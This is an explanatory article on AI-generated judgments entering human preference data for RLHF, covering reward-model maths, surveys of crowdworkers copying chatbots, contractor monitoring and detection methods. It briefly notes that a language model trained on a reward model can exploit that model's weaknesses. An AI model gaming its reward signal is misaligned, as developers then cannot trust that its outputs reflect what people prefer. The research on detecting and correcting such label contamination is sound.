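# AI raters in human preference data: effects on reward models and methods of detection

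## What AI raters are and how they get into human preference data

Human preference data records people's judgments about which of a language model's answers is better. Developers use these judgments to train models to give answers people prefer, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An AI rater is an AI system that makes these judgments in place of a person. Some developers use AI raters because they cost less, and label the judgments as AI-generated. In other cases, people hired to give their own opinion paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer, which the dataset records as a human judgment.

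An AI rater is a model or program whose judgment enters a dataset as a rating or preference, either directly or through a person who copies it. Its labels are declared if the dataset marks them as AI judgments, and undeclared if it records them as human judgments. The effect of an undeclared label depends on how developers use labels to train a model.

### From one comparison to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers high scores.

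*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey, uses a real example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from several language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and recent sources are worth checking. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. The prompt, the two responses and a label for the preferred one make up a preference pair. Nobody can tell from the pair alone whether the person knew the answer, looked it up, liked the longer and more careful reply, or asked a chatbot which one to pick.

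To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and add a component that produces a single number. For any prompt and response, the result is a score. The link between scores and labels comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952: the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores, and a logistic curve turns that difference into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores, then

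P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that raters will choose the Ramaphosa answer 82% of the time. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would also yield 82%, and equal scores would yield 50%. Training makes the recorded labels as probable as possible by adjusting the scores to minimise a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. The penalty is 0.20 if the label favours the Ramaphosa answer and 1.70 if it favours the Zuma answer. A label that contradicts the current scores therefore changes them more than one that agrees with them. The formula has no term for who produced the label or how, and in the standard method every label has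 the same weight.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Liu and colleagues note that developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, because a language model trained this way can exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. Some newer methods, the best known being direct preference optimization, train the language model directly on the pairs without a separate reward model, but they still depend on the same labels.

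### Random clicks and fixed profiles

Some bad labels do more harm than others, and the error rate doesn't predict the harm well. The table below uses invented data to show how three raters labeled the same ten pairs of answers. The first rater is a careful person, the second clicks at random, and the third is a program that always picks the longer answer, so its row also shows which answer in each pair is longer.

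| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Matches with careful person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful person | A | B | B | A | B | A | A | B | B | A | – |
| Random clicker | A | A | A | B | B | A | B | B | A | A | 5 |
| Longer-answer program | A | B | A | A | B | A | B | B | A | B | 6 |

The program is the better rater by number of matches, six to five, but its misses are systematic. All four (pairs 3, 7, 9 and 10) favour the longer answer, and the program would repeat them exactly on a second pass. The random clicker misses five pairs, choosing the longer answer in three and the shorter in two, and would miss different pairs on a second pass. Over thousands of pairs, random clicks make the differences between scores less clear without favouring any kind of answer, whereas the program's mistakes consistently push up the scores of longer answers.

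An automated rater has a fixed profile, meaning a stable rule or set of preferences that it applies to every item, so its departures from human judgment repeat instead of averaging out. A language model is less consistent than a rule about length, because its verdict can change with the wording of the request or from one run to the next. The fixed profile is therefore an approximation for language models, and how good an approximation it is has to be measured.

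Human raters share biases too. Lambert lists preferences for long answers, certain formatting and flattery among the known biases of preference data, and traces several of them to the human raters. His rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data "low-noise and high-bias". The difference is one of degree, and it depends a good deal on how many different sets of tastes the data contains. The tastes of a thousand people partly offset one another, but if they all consult the same chatbot, their ratings all reflect that chatbot's tastes.

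### Declared AI feedback

AI raters first entered preference data openly. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) described how Anthropic had trained a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. The researchers replaced crowdworkers with a language model, which they called the feedback model. They gave it a conversation, a written principle, and two responses marked (A) and (B), then used the probability it assigned to each letter as the label. A label could therefore be 0.7 for A instead of a plain vote for A. The researchers wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. One asked for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

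This produced 182,831 AI comparisons, all about harmlessness. The team combined them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness and trained one reward model on the full set. The AI share (ε), the fraction of labels in a pool that come from AI raters, was about 0.57. The source of each label was known because the AI and human raters had answered different kinds of question.

Bai and colleagues named the approach reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A year later, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) reported that AI labels gave results comparable to those from human labels in summarisation and dialogue, which strengthened the case for AI labels as a cheaper replacement. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists humans and language models as the two sources of preferences.

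Lambert now calls RLAIF a default method. He says one human preference costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent. According to him, leading companies still treat human data as a competitive advantage, and outsiders do not know what balance of human and AI preferences went into the latest models.

### Hired raters who copy a chatbot

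Human raters are tempted to use AI themselves because of the same difference in price and effort. In one OpenAI project, people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve the company's models, according to leaked documents reported by Cox (2026) in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*. According to Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, an Italian account of that report, contractors sum up in a sentence what the user wants, compare four responses, and note at least three points on which the responses meet or miss the intended behaviour. They score each response from 1 to 7 and have to justify their choice in writing. A chatbot can produce all of this from one pasted request.

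International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which relays an investigation by 404 Media, describes workers who were removed from OpenAI projects for using AI. Mercor, a firm that supplies such workers, told 404 Media that its contracts strictly prohibit language models, but one worker said that colleagues use AI "all the time". Another contractor, who had trained models for several firms, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one, so bad labels do not always come from AI.

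Copying can also begin with a more limited use of a chatbot. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays interviews by New Scientist, describes a worker, called "Carol," who first used a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines and then found it easier to put everything through one. Her account concerns written material, such as scenarios for training tasks, so it illustrates the temptation to rely on a chatbot but is weaker evidence of copied ratings.

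*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal model of copying. For each question, a rater can obtain a high-effort signal X, their own careful judgment, and a low-effort signal Z, such as a chatbot's answer. Under what the paper calls a naive strategy, the rater reports X with some probability below 1 and otherwise reports something that does not depend on X, such as a random choice or Z. One rater's data can therefore contain both honest and copied labels. Two raters' low-effort signals may also agree more closely than their careful judgments do, especially if the signals come from models with similar training data. A manager who treats agreement between raters as a sign of care would then reward copying.

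The formal model assumes that X and Z are linked only through the true answer. If a rater reads the chatbot's view before forming their own, as in Carol's first habit, Z shapes X and the assumption fails. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this kind of assistance openly with 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations in subjective tasks. Suggestions from a language model did not make the annotators faster, but did make them more confident. A rater who relies on a chatbot may therefore feel that the judgment is their own.

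### Automated accounts on open pages

Developers also collect preferences from the public. Lambert describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, ChatGPT screens that offer a user two answers to choose between, and Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two models and vote. A script could cast these votes. It might follow a crude rule, or pass both answers to a language model and click on its choice. This possibility is inferred from how the pages work and is not a documented source of training data. Even if a bot's votes were counted, they would not always reach a reward model, since some operators use such votes only to compare models.

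### Why declaration matters

Suppose a chatbot compares two answers and prefers B, largely because B is longer. If the label is declared as AI-generated, the developer has a cheap piece of evidence with a known origin. The developer can give it less weight, compare it with human labels on similar pairs, or delete it if the chatbot turns out to overrate length. When Bai and colleagues trained too long on their AI-labelled data, their assistant began to pad its replies with phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Declaring the labels had not prevented this bias, but the team knew which principles to change. They rewrote some of them to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

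If a hired rater copies the same preference for B, the developer pays the human price for it and has no reason to treat it differently from any other human label. This does the most damage on the items where human judgment matters most. Lambert describes research in which the best results came from sending difficult items to people and most of the rest to an AI. If those people consult a chatbot, the developer gets AI judgments on the difficult items it wanted people to judge.

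Undeclared AI labels also distort evaluations of AI judges. If a judge agrees with real human labels 70% of the time, but a fifth of the supposedly human labels are exact copies of its own, its measured agreement rises to 76% (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100%), although the judge is no better. Schroeder and colleagues warn that in tasks with more than one plausible answer, even AI suggestions shown openly to annotators can affect later evaluations of language models in this way.

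Zhang and colleagues accept that AI-assisted labels can be more accurate or coherent than human ones. In the South African example, a well-informed model would judge the facts better than a rater who had never heard of either politician. But this advantage is limited to questions that have a correct answer. Whether the added advice to check recent sources was welcome or tiresome depends on what people like, and a label copied from a chatbot doesn't show that.

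### Two meanings of contamination

Contamination here means the presence of AI judgments in data that its users take to be human. The word has an older and more common use in machine learning, for test questions that leak into a model's training data and inflate its test scores. The two problems are independent. For example, UltraFeedback, a well-known collection of preferences from AI raters, is not contaminated in the sense used here, because its labels are declared as AI-generated. But Lambert reports that the developers of Tülu 3, an openly documented language model, found questions from the TruthfulQA test among UltraFeedback's prompts by searching for matching runs of eight words or word fragments. This kind of search cannot find an undeclared AI preference, because a rater who copies an AI's choice leaves the same record as one who makes that choice independently.

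## How often people hired to judge hand the work to AI

Researchers have mostly measured paid workers' use of AI in written text, where it leaves traces. The best-known estimates, 33–46% in one study and 34% in another, come from summaries and survey answers. None of the studies below measured how often hired raters copy an AI's choice between two responses, so their figures are not estimates of the AI share in a preference dataset. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* that researchers still know little about how AI use differs between platforms and types of task.

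### Estimates from crowd workers' summaries

The first estimate came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) had workers summarise research paper abstracts, a task taken from an older study. They used keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise AI text to estimate that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

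Four to six weeks later, a larger team with the same lead researchers ran the task on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for academic studies. They asked 161 workers for summaries and gave them no instructions about AI (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*). The paper's preprint dates from October 2023, so both sets of figures describe the first year of ChatGPT.

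The team trained its classifier on summaries that people had written before chatbots were common and on summaries by ChatGPT and GPT-4. The classifier then gave a probability that a language model had written each of the 161 new summaries. The team used these probabilities to estimate the share written by a language model in three ways. Counting every summary with a probability above 50% gave 33.3%. Averaging the probabilities, after adjusting them to match how often the classifier was right, gave 35.2%. Correcting the simple count for the classifier's error rates gave 35.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 27.8% to 43.0%.

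The usual form of this correction is short. Let p be the true share of AI summaries, α the share of human summaries that the classifier wrongly flags, and β the share of AI summaries that it misses. The share it flags, q, is then

q = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α, which gives p = (q − α) / (1 − α − β).

With q = 33.3% and hypothetical error rates of α = 2% and β = 10%, p is 35.6%. The correction depends on accurate error rates. The team estimated its own rates on its training data, where the AI summaries were unedited model output. If workers rewrite a chatbot's draft, the classifier may miss more of these summaries, and the true share would be higher than the estimate.

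Copying and pasting provided a separate check on the classifier, which had no information about it. About 53% of the workers pasted text. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries with pasted text and only 9% of the others, so it was probably detecting real AI use. But pasting alone is poor evidence that a particular worker used AI. The classifier did not flag nearly half of the summaries with pasted text, and a person can draft a summary in another window and paste it in.

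The researchers chose this task because it is laborious for people and easy for a language model, so the 2023 rates for tasks less suited to AI may well have been lower. They expected workers to start using AI for multiple-choice questions too, if they weren't already, but did not test this. Choosing between two responses takes less writing than a summary, so a chatbot saves less effort. But comparing two long technical answers is hard work, and copying a chatbot's choice leaves little evidence, so it isn't obvious whether workers would use AI more or less for comparisons than for summaries.

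### What requests and hurdles changed

The same team then tried to reduce AI use. It randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine groups, one for each combination of three instructions and three formats. Workers got no instruction about AI, an indirect request to summarise the abstract in their own words, or a direct request not to use language models. They saw the abstract as normal text, as text with copying and pasting disabled, or as an image.

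The classifier estimated AI use at 27.6% without any restriction and 15.9% with a direct request and the abstract shown as an image. The direct request, the image and the copy-paste block each produced a statistically significant reduction in estimated use. The indirect request had no statistically significant effect (a 2% decrease, p = 0.38). Workers who knew about studies tracking ChatGPT use were no less likely to use it. Those who often used ChatGPT in daily life were 18.7% more likely to use it for the task.

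These measures had drawbacks. Workers who received the direct request kept 5.8% fewer of the abstract's important keywords in their summaries, perhaps because they had become wary of copying phrases from the original. Blocking copy and paste also removed a useful sign of AI use. Showing the abstract as an image is probably less of an obstacle now than in 2023, because ChatGPT gained the ability to read images while the team was writing its article.

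The experiment also shows why asking people afterwards isn't enough. The methods section of *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* describes two strict signs of AI use, an implausibly short completion time and stray elements of ChatGPT's web page in the pasted text. These signs pointed to 31 workers, of whom only 11 admitted using a language model. Another 31 of the remaining 689 admitted it, for a total of 42 of 720, or about 6%, far below what the classifier suggested. The classifier could be wrong about some of the others, but most workers with the strict signs denied using AI, so self-reports in this experiment were clearly too low.

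### What survey participants admit

People may be more candid about using AI when admitting it carries no penalty. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) report that 34% of their survey participants said they had used language models to help answer open-ended survey questions. The researchers questioned about 800 people on Prolific and promised that admitting AI use would not affect their eligibility for future studies, according to Zulkey's (2024) account for Stanford's business school, *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*.

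The 34% and the classifier's 35% measure different things, so one doesn't confirm the other. The classifier estimated what share of the summaries in one task came from AI, while Zhang, Xu and Alvero counted people who had used AI in at least some of their survey work. About a quarter of the participants said they sometimes used it, and fewer than 10% said they used it very frequently. Suppose, for illustration, that 25% of people use AI for one answer in five and another 9% use it for four answers in five. Then 34% of the people are users, but only about 12% of the answers involve AI (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.09 × 0.8). A developer who wanted to know the AI share of a dataset would need the share of answers.

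Not all of the participants' reasons for using AI apply to ratings either. The most common was needing help to express their thoughts, which matters for writing a justification but not for clicking A or B. Many also said they used AI when they found the instructions unclear, which could easily happen in preference work, where raters have to interpret guidelines about what makes a response good.

Participants who were new to Prolific, male, Black, Republican or college-educated were also more likely to report using AI. If a similar pattern held among people who rate AI responses, copying AI answers would remove more of some groups' judgments than others', and the dataset's records of its raters would no longer show whose preferences it contained. Janet Xu, one of the researchers, cautioned that the pattern could change as people adopted the technology.

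### Better summaries, but more alike

AI help did not make the crowd workers' summaries worse by the usual measure, the share of important keywords they retained. In the Prolific experiments, that share was 40.1% for summaries the classifier attributed to AI and 31.2% for those it attributed to people. Earlier research had found that this measure closely tracks human ratings of quality.

The AI summaries were also more alike. They scored 45.6% on a measure of homogeneity, against 27.1% for the human ones, and 91.4 against 87.4 on a second measure of similarity between texts. Some of this difference may come from the method, because a classifier that detects a typical AI style will tend to select summaries that resemble one another and leave AI-assisted summaries with an unusual style in the human group.

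*Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* avoids this problem by using text of known origin. It compares human answers from three studies that predated ChatGPT with answers the researchers generated using language models. The AI answers were again more homogeneous, and also more positive, especially on sensitive questions about social groups. Zulkey reports that the human answers used more concrete and emotional language, including more dehumanising descriptions of Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. An unpleasant answer can still accurately record what someone thinks, which is the purpose of an opinion survey. However, the AI text was a simulation, and real participants may edit a chatbot's answer or use it only to polish their own.

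Both results support the worry that copying reduces the variety of human responses, but only in their wording. Two people can write very different summaries and still prefer the same response, and two chatbots with the same style can disagree about which response is better. To find out whether AI choices are also more uniform than human choices, researchers would have to compare the judgments directly.

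### What researchers notice in their own data

Between August 2025 and March 2026, Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of these, 100 had run crowdsourcing studies that asked for free-text answers, and 44 of the 100 had observed AI use in their data. Of the same 100, 58 had used crowd workers to evaluate model outputs, and 38 had collected training data for machine-learning models.

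The 44% is a share of researchers, so it can't be compared with the estimates for workers. A researcher who found one AI answer among thousands counts the same as one who found hundreds. Researchers who worried about the problem may have been more likely to take part, which would raise the figure, while undetected cases would lower it. Among researchers with more than five years of crowdsourcing experience, 60% had seen AI use. Velutharambath and colleagues take this as a hint that less experienced researchers miss cases, but more experienced researchers have also run more studies in which to find them.

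The table below shows what made the 44 researchers suspicious. The counts are calculated from the survey's percentages, and the last column gives a judgment of whether each sign would still be available if a worker submitted only a choice between two responses.

| Sign of AI use | Researchers (of 44) | Available for a bare choice? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-like writing style | 28 | No |
| Unusually fast completion | 28 | Yes |
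| Overly fluent or generic answers | 19 | No |
| High similarity between workers' answers | 14 | Partly, but honest raters also agree |
| Markup formatting in the text | 14 | No |
| Close resemblance to known AI output | 13 | Partly, if the AI's choice is known |
| Worker disclosed AI use | 9 | Yes |
| Automated detection tool | 5 | No |

Speed is the only common sign that fully survives the move from text to ratings. Most of the others depend on wording.

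Of the 44 researchers, 93.2% had expected AI use before they collected their data, and about three-quarters of those had taken precautions. Among the researchers who took precautions, about 68% warned workers about AI, 61% used attention checks (questions designed to catch careless answers), 32% disabled copy and paste, and 19% added CAPTCHAs meant to stop automated programs. Half of the ten researchers who took no precautions had been unsure what to do.

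The 44 researchers could report more than one response. Of these, 25 excluded the suspect answers, 12 kept them with a label saying that they might be AI-generated, and 11 set them aside for separate analysis. Six kept them without any special treatment, so undeclared AI answers can end up in a published dataset even after someone has noticed them. Seventeen researchers rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers, and 7 withheld payment, while 13 took no action against anyone. Nine of the survey's own 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of it.

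### Accounts from AI training work

The accounts described here come from workers and leaked documents, and include no comparable figures published by the firms that collect human feedback for AI developers. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), three contractors on OpenAI projects described their work anonymously. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

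Another contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught." Some of the projects can include more than 10,000 people, according to an internal document, so "tons" could mean a small percentage or a large one. The contractor also described Slack channels where colleagues post examples and ask whether they are AI. The answer is usually yes, but people post examples that already look suspicious, so this doesn't show how common AI use is either. These accounts are good evidence that contractors use AI and that their employers sometimes catch them, but they don't show how often, or whether the dismissed workers had copied their scores, their written comments or both.

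The documents describe enforcement in more detail. Some contractors review others' work, and one document bars them from using GPTZero or any other AI detector because the tools "are not reliable". The ban also covers Grammarly and AI translation. Reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation such as too many em dashes, and very fast work. They must judge the overall pattern rather than rely on one clue, and they may not tell the worker what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide. This secrecy is sensible, but it makes it hard for an innocent worker to answer an accusation.

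Mercor, which had employed two of the contractors, told Cox that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. In its statement, Mercor did not say how many people it had removed or how it confirms that someone used AI.

Interviews published by New Scientist in June 2026 suggest that a careful worker can avoid detection. In HuffPost Greece's account, a worker with the pseudonym "Alice" said AI use was very widespread, even though every company she had worked for had clear rules against it and was visibly trying to catch people. She told the chatbot to avoid the usual signs of AI writing and thought only careless users got caught. If she is right, the cases reviewers find are a poor sample of all cases, because they come from the workers who make the least effort to hide.

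"Bob" used AI against the rules, then was promoted to a job that included catching others who did. He said managers' attitudes ranged from mild tolerance to an outright ban. His team received screenshots of workers' desktops, taken at random moments, and found chatbots open in other tabs or minimised, as well as folders whose names revealed AI use. The platform was Outlier and the monitoring tool was Hubstaff, according to passages apparently from the New Scientist article that users posted in a forum thread started by Infrapink.

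Alice blamed low pay and short, insecure contracts, and said companies wanting good data should offer good contracts. But pay in this industry varies widely, and International Business Times Australia mentions reported rates above $50 an hour on some OpenAI assignments. None of the accounts compares AI use at different rates of pay, so it's unclear how much a better contract would help.

Training on AI-generated content can cause model collapse, a severe decline in a model's quality. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that this was probably not happening in practice, because even 10% human data could prevent it. Although that might prevent collapse, a preference dataset with 90% AI labels may still not represent human preferences.

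### Checks on raters and the risk of false accusations

Preference tasks often ask for a choice and a written justification, and a rater may use AI for only one of them. One rater might read both responses, prefer A, and ask a chatbot to correct the grammar of the explanation. A reviewer who judges by style may flag this rater, although the preference is entirely human. Another rater might paste both responses into a chatbot, copy its choice, and write two clumsy sentences to support it, and would probably pass the same review. Style checks therefore provide evidence about the text, but only indirect evidence about the label.

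It is not unusual for raters to make their own judgments and use AI only for the wording. When Velutharambath and colleagues asked when AI use in crowdsourcing would be acceptable, 22 of 120 respondents mentioned editing or polishing the worker's language, and 6 mentioned help for non-native speakers. A company can forbid these uses, and consistent rules are easier to enforce, but it should not assume that everyone who breaks the rule has also copied the judgment from AI.

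Timing is more useful because it applies to choices as well as text. A rater who compares two long responses in four seconds has not read them, whether the choice came from a chatbot, a script or a guess. Velutharambath and colleagues therefore treat very fast work as a good reason to exclude an answer for low effort, even without proof of AI use. Timing is much weaker evidence when raters work at ordinary speeds. In the Prolific experiment, workers who admitted AI use took 21.9% less time than the others, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers made AI harder to use. In the study by Schroeder and colleagues, AI suggestions did not make annotators faster. A rater who copies from a chatbot and knows about the time check can also wait before clicking.

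Copy-paste blocks and random screenshots make it harder to copy a task into a chatbot. But a worker can still photograph the screen with a phone, which screenshots of the monitored computer would not show. Screenshots can provide direct evidence, such as the task text in a chatbot window. An open chatbot tab alone is weaker evidence, because the worker may have used it for something else.

A direct request not to use AI is easy to make, and in the Prolific experiment it worked better than vaguely asking people to use their own words. Velutharambath and colleagues warn that a request can also give workers the idea of using AI, and recommend short, meaningful tasks that people want to do themselves. One of their respondents prefers a small in-house group with regular random checks. Such a group costs more per label, but it could suit the difficult comparisons where developers most need human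 judgment.

The share of accusations that are false depends on how common copying from AI is, as well as on the accuracy of the check. Suppose a check catches 60% of copiers and wrongly flags 5% of honest raters. If 300 of 1,000 raters copy, it flags 180 copiers and 35 honest raters, so about 16% of the accusations are false. If only 100 copy, the same check flags 60 copiers and 45 honest raters, and about 43% are false. Without a measured rate of copying for preference labels, a company that dismisses raters based on such a check can't know what share of its accusations are false.

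Excluding a label requires less certainty than dismissing a worker, because a developer that drops a few honest labels loses some data, while a wrongly dismissed worker loses income and perhaps access to the platform. Exclusion can still distort a dataset if the check flags some groups, such as people who use translation software, more often than others. Velutharambath and colleagues advise researchers to disclose their criteria and compare results before and after filtering. For preference data, a developer could train one reward model with the suspect labels and one without, then check whether the two rank responses differently.

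## What a fixed-profile rater does to a learned reward

The share of AI labels in most preference datasets is unknown, but the Bradley–Terry model can be used to calculate how any given share would change the scores. The harm depends heavily on how evenly people are divided. If the AI raters almost always choose the less popular option, one AI label in ten can be enough to cancel the human preference where opinion is nearly split, but it would take almost half of the labels where nine people in ten agree.

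### Mixing human and AI labels

Take one prompt with two responses, A and B. People prefer A with probability p, and AI raters prefer it with probability q. For a single chatbot that always gives the same verdict, q is 0 or 1. If the raters in a pool consult several chatbots, q is the share of the AI labels that favour A. With an AI share of ε, the share of all labels that favour A is

P = (1 − ε)p + εq.

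Training depends only on P. If d is the score gap r(A) − r(B), the average penalty per label is −P ln σ(d) − (1 − P) ln(1 − σ(d)). The slope of this penalty is σ(d) − P, so the penalty is lowest where σ(d) = P. The fitted gap is therefore the log-odds of P:

d = ln(P / (1 − P)).

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves the same equality for any number of responses if the pooled preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model.

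The gap changes sign when P drops below one half. If most people prefer A (p > 0.5) and most AI labels favour B (q < 0.5), this happens once

ε > (p − 0.5) / (p − q).

Suppose 55% of people prefer response A to response B, but AI raters choose A only 5% of the time. Without AI labels, the reward gap between A and B is ln(0.55/0.45), or +0.20. When AI raters supply 10% of the labels, the share of labels favouring A is exactly 50% and the two responses get equal scores. When they supply 20%, that share falls to 45% and the gap is −0.20, which favours B even though most people prefer A.

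The table gives the AI share at which the ranking flips for other values of p and q.

| People who prefer A | AI raters choose A 5% of the time | AI raters choose A 30% of the time | AI raters choose A 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 70% | 31% | 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 47% | 67% | 89% |

A rater who clicks at random (q = 0.5) pulls P towards 50% but never past it. At a share of 20%, random clicks lower P from 55% to 54% and the gap from 0.20 to 0.16. They can hide a weak preference in a small dataset, but the preference becomes visible as the data grows. More data of the same kind does not correct the effect of the fixed profile above, because P settles on the wrong side of 50%.

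Some methods for handling bad labels assume errors that are closer to random clicking. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) focuses on flipped labels, which record the opposite of the true preference, and assumes that they make up less than half of the data. Random flips would have to reverse every label to turn 55% into 45%. The fixed-profile rater makes the same change with a fifth of the labels because all of its departures from human opinion go in the same direction.

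The pooled labels for this pair would not reveal the problem, since a purely human population in which 45% prefer A would produce the same data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey, reports more generally that when annotators have different preferences and the data contains only pairwise choices, nobody can recover the underlying mix of preferences from a finite dataset.

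Prompts often have more than two candidate responses. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) showed that Bradley–Terry training on raters with unrecorded differences ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Because the score is an average over raters, a pool with an AI share of ε again scores each response at (1 − ε) times the human score plus ε times the AI score. If A and B have Borda scores of 0.55 and 0.50 among people but 0.20 and 0.80 among AI raters, B overtakes A at an AI share of about 8%.

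### When voting makes matters worse

A common way to reduce random errors is to collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority choice. If five people each prefer A with probability 0.55, A wins 59% of the time, slightly more often than with a single label.

If two of the five raters are replaced with raters who always choose B, A wins only if all three humans choose it, which has a probability of 0.55³, or about 17%. Without voting, 33% of the individual labels would favour A. Voting therefore widens the gap in B's favour from −0.71 to −1.61. Even one such rater in five makes voting counterproductive for this pair, because A wins 39% of the majority votes but would receive 44% of the individual labels.

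Voting exaggerates the lead of whichever side has the larger expected share of labels. If 90% of people prefer A, then with the same two AI raters, A gets 54% of the individual labels but wins 73% of the votes. Voting therefore protects clear human preferences but damages close ones, which a small AI share can also flip.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many developers take majority votes before fitting the reward model, which changes the voting rule that training follows from Borda to Copeland. The Copeland rule counts how many head-to-head contests each response wins, so a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% majority. A few AI labels that change the winner of a close contest therefore have the same effect as a near-unanimous vote.

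### How many independent opinions a group of AI raters holds

The two AI raters in the voting example agree by construction. Real chatbots differ, and their mistakes might offset one another if raters consulted enough of them. Whether this happens depends on how often the chatbots make the same mistake on the same item. Survey statisticians measure the loss of independence with the effective sample size,

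n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of raters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0, ten raters count as ten. With ρ = 1, they count as one. For any value in between, n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, however many raters join.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. Their tasks included deciding whether one sentence followed from another. A hundred people had judged each item, and an answer counted as an error if it differed from the human majority. On the main dataset ρ was 0.39, so the nine models had an effective size of only 2.2. Their majority vote was right on 72% of the items, while a simulation of nine equally accurate but independent models reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

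The pattern also held for preferences on pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, where the same nine models had an effective size of 2.0. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the shortfall in accuracy, even when they could use the correct answers to set the weights.

Kohli estimates the effective size of human panels at 4.0 to 5.8, roughly twice that of the models. The comparison is approximate because the estimate treats annotators as interchangeable and draws ten human labels per item instead of nine. It is still consistent with the idea that people's mistakes cancel out more than chatbots' do.

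More capable models don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. The three averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of 0.21 on a larger RewardBench sample and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

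A panel of judges can have a larger effective size and still be less accurate. On the 400 pairs, the ten small judges had a larger effective size than the three frontier models, but their majority vote was right 60% of the time, against 93% for the frontier models. In a preference dataset, correlated errors matter because they keep q away from one half. If different chatbots tend to make the same mistake on the same pair, raters who consult different chatbots still push the reward model in the same direction.

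The evidence is mixed on whether combining model families helps. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, and all 21 together were equivalent to 2.6 independent judges. But Kohli found almost no difference between same-family and cross-family pairs on the main dataset, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies.

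Correlated votes also make a developer too confident in a result. Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 pairs from one RewardBench category and tested whether the ten judges significantly favoured the better responses. They found a significant difference in 79% of samples when the test treated every vote as independent, but in only 52% when it treated each pair as one observation. A developer who believes that ten copied labels are ten human opinions would make the mistake of treating them as independent.

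This loss of certainty is separate from the shift in P. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Together they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters, so the estimate is less precise than the number of labels suggests. If some raters share a bias, the average label shifts by the same amount whether or not their answers are correlated, and the shift remains however many labels are collected.

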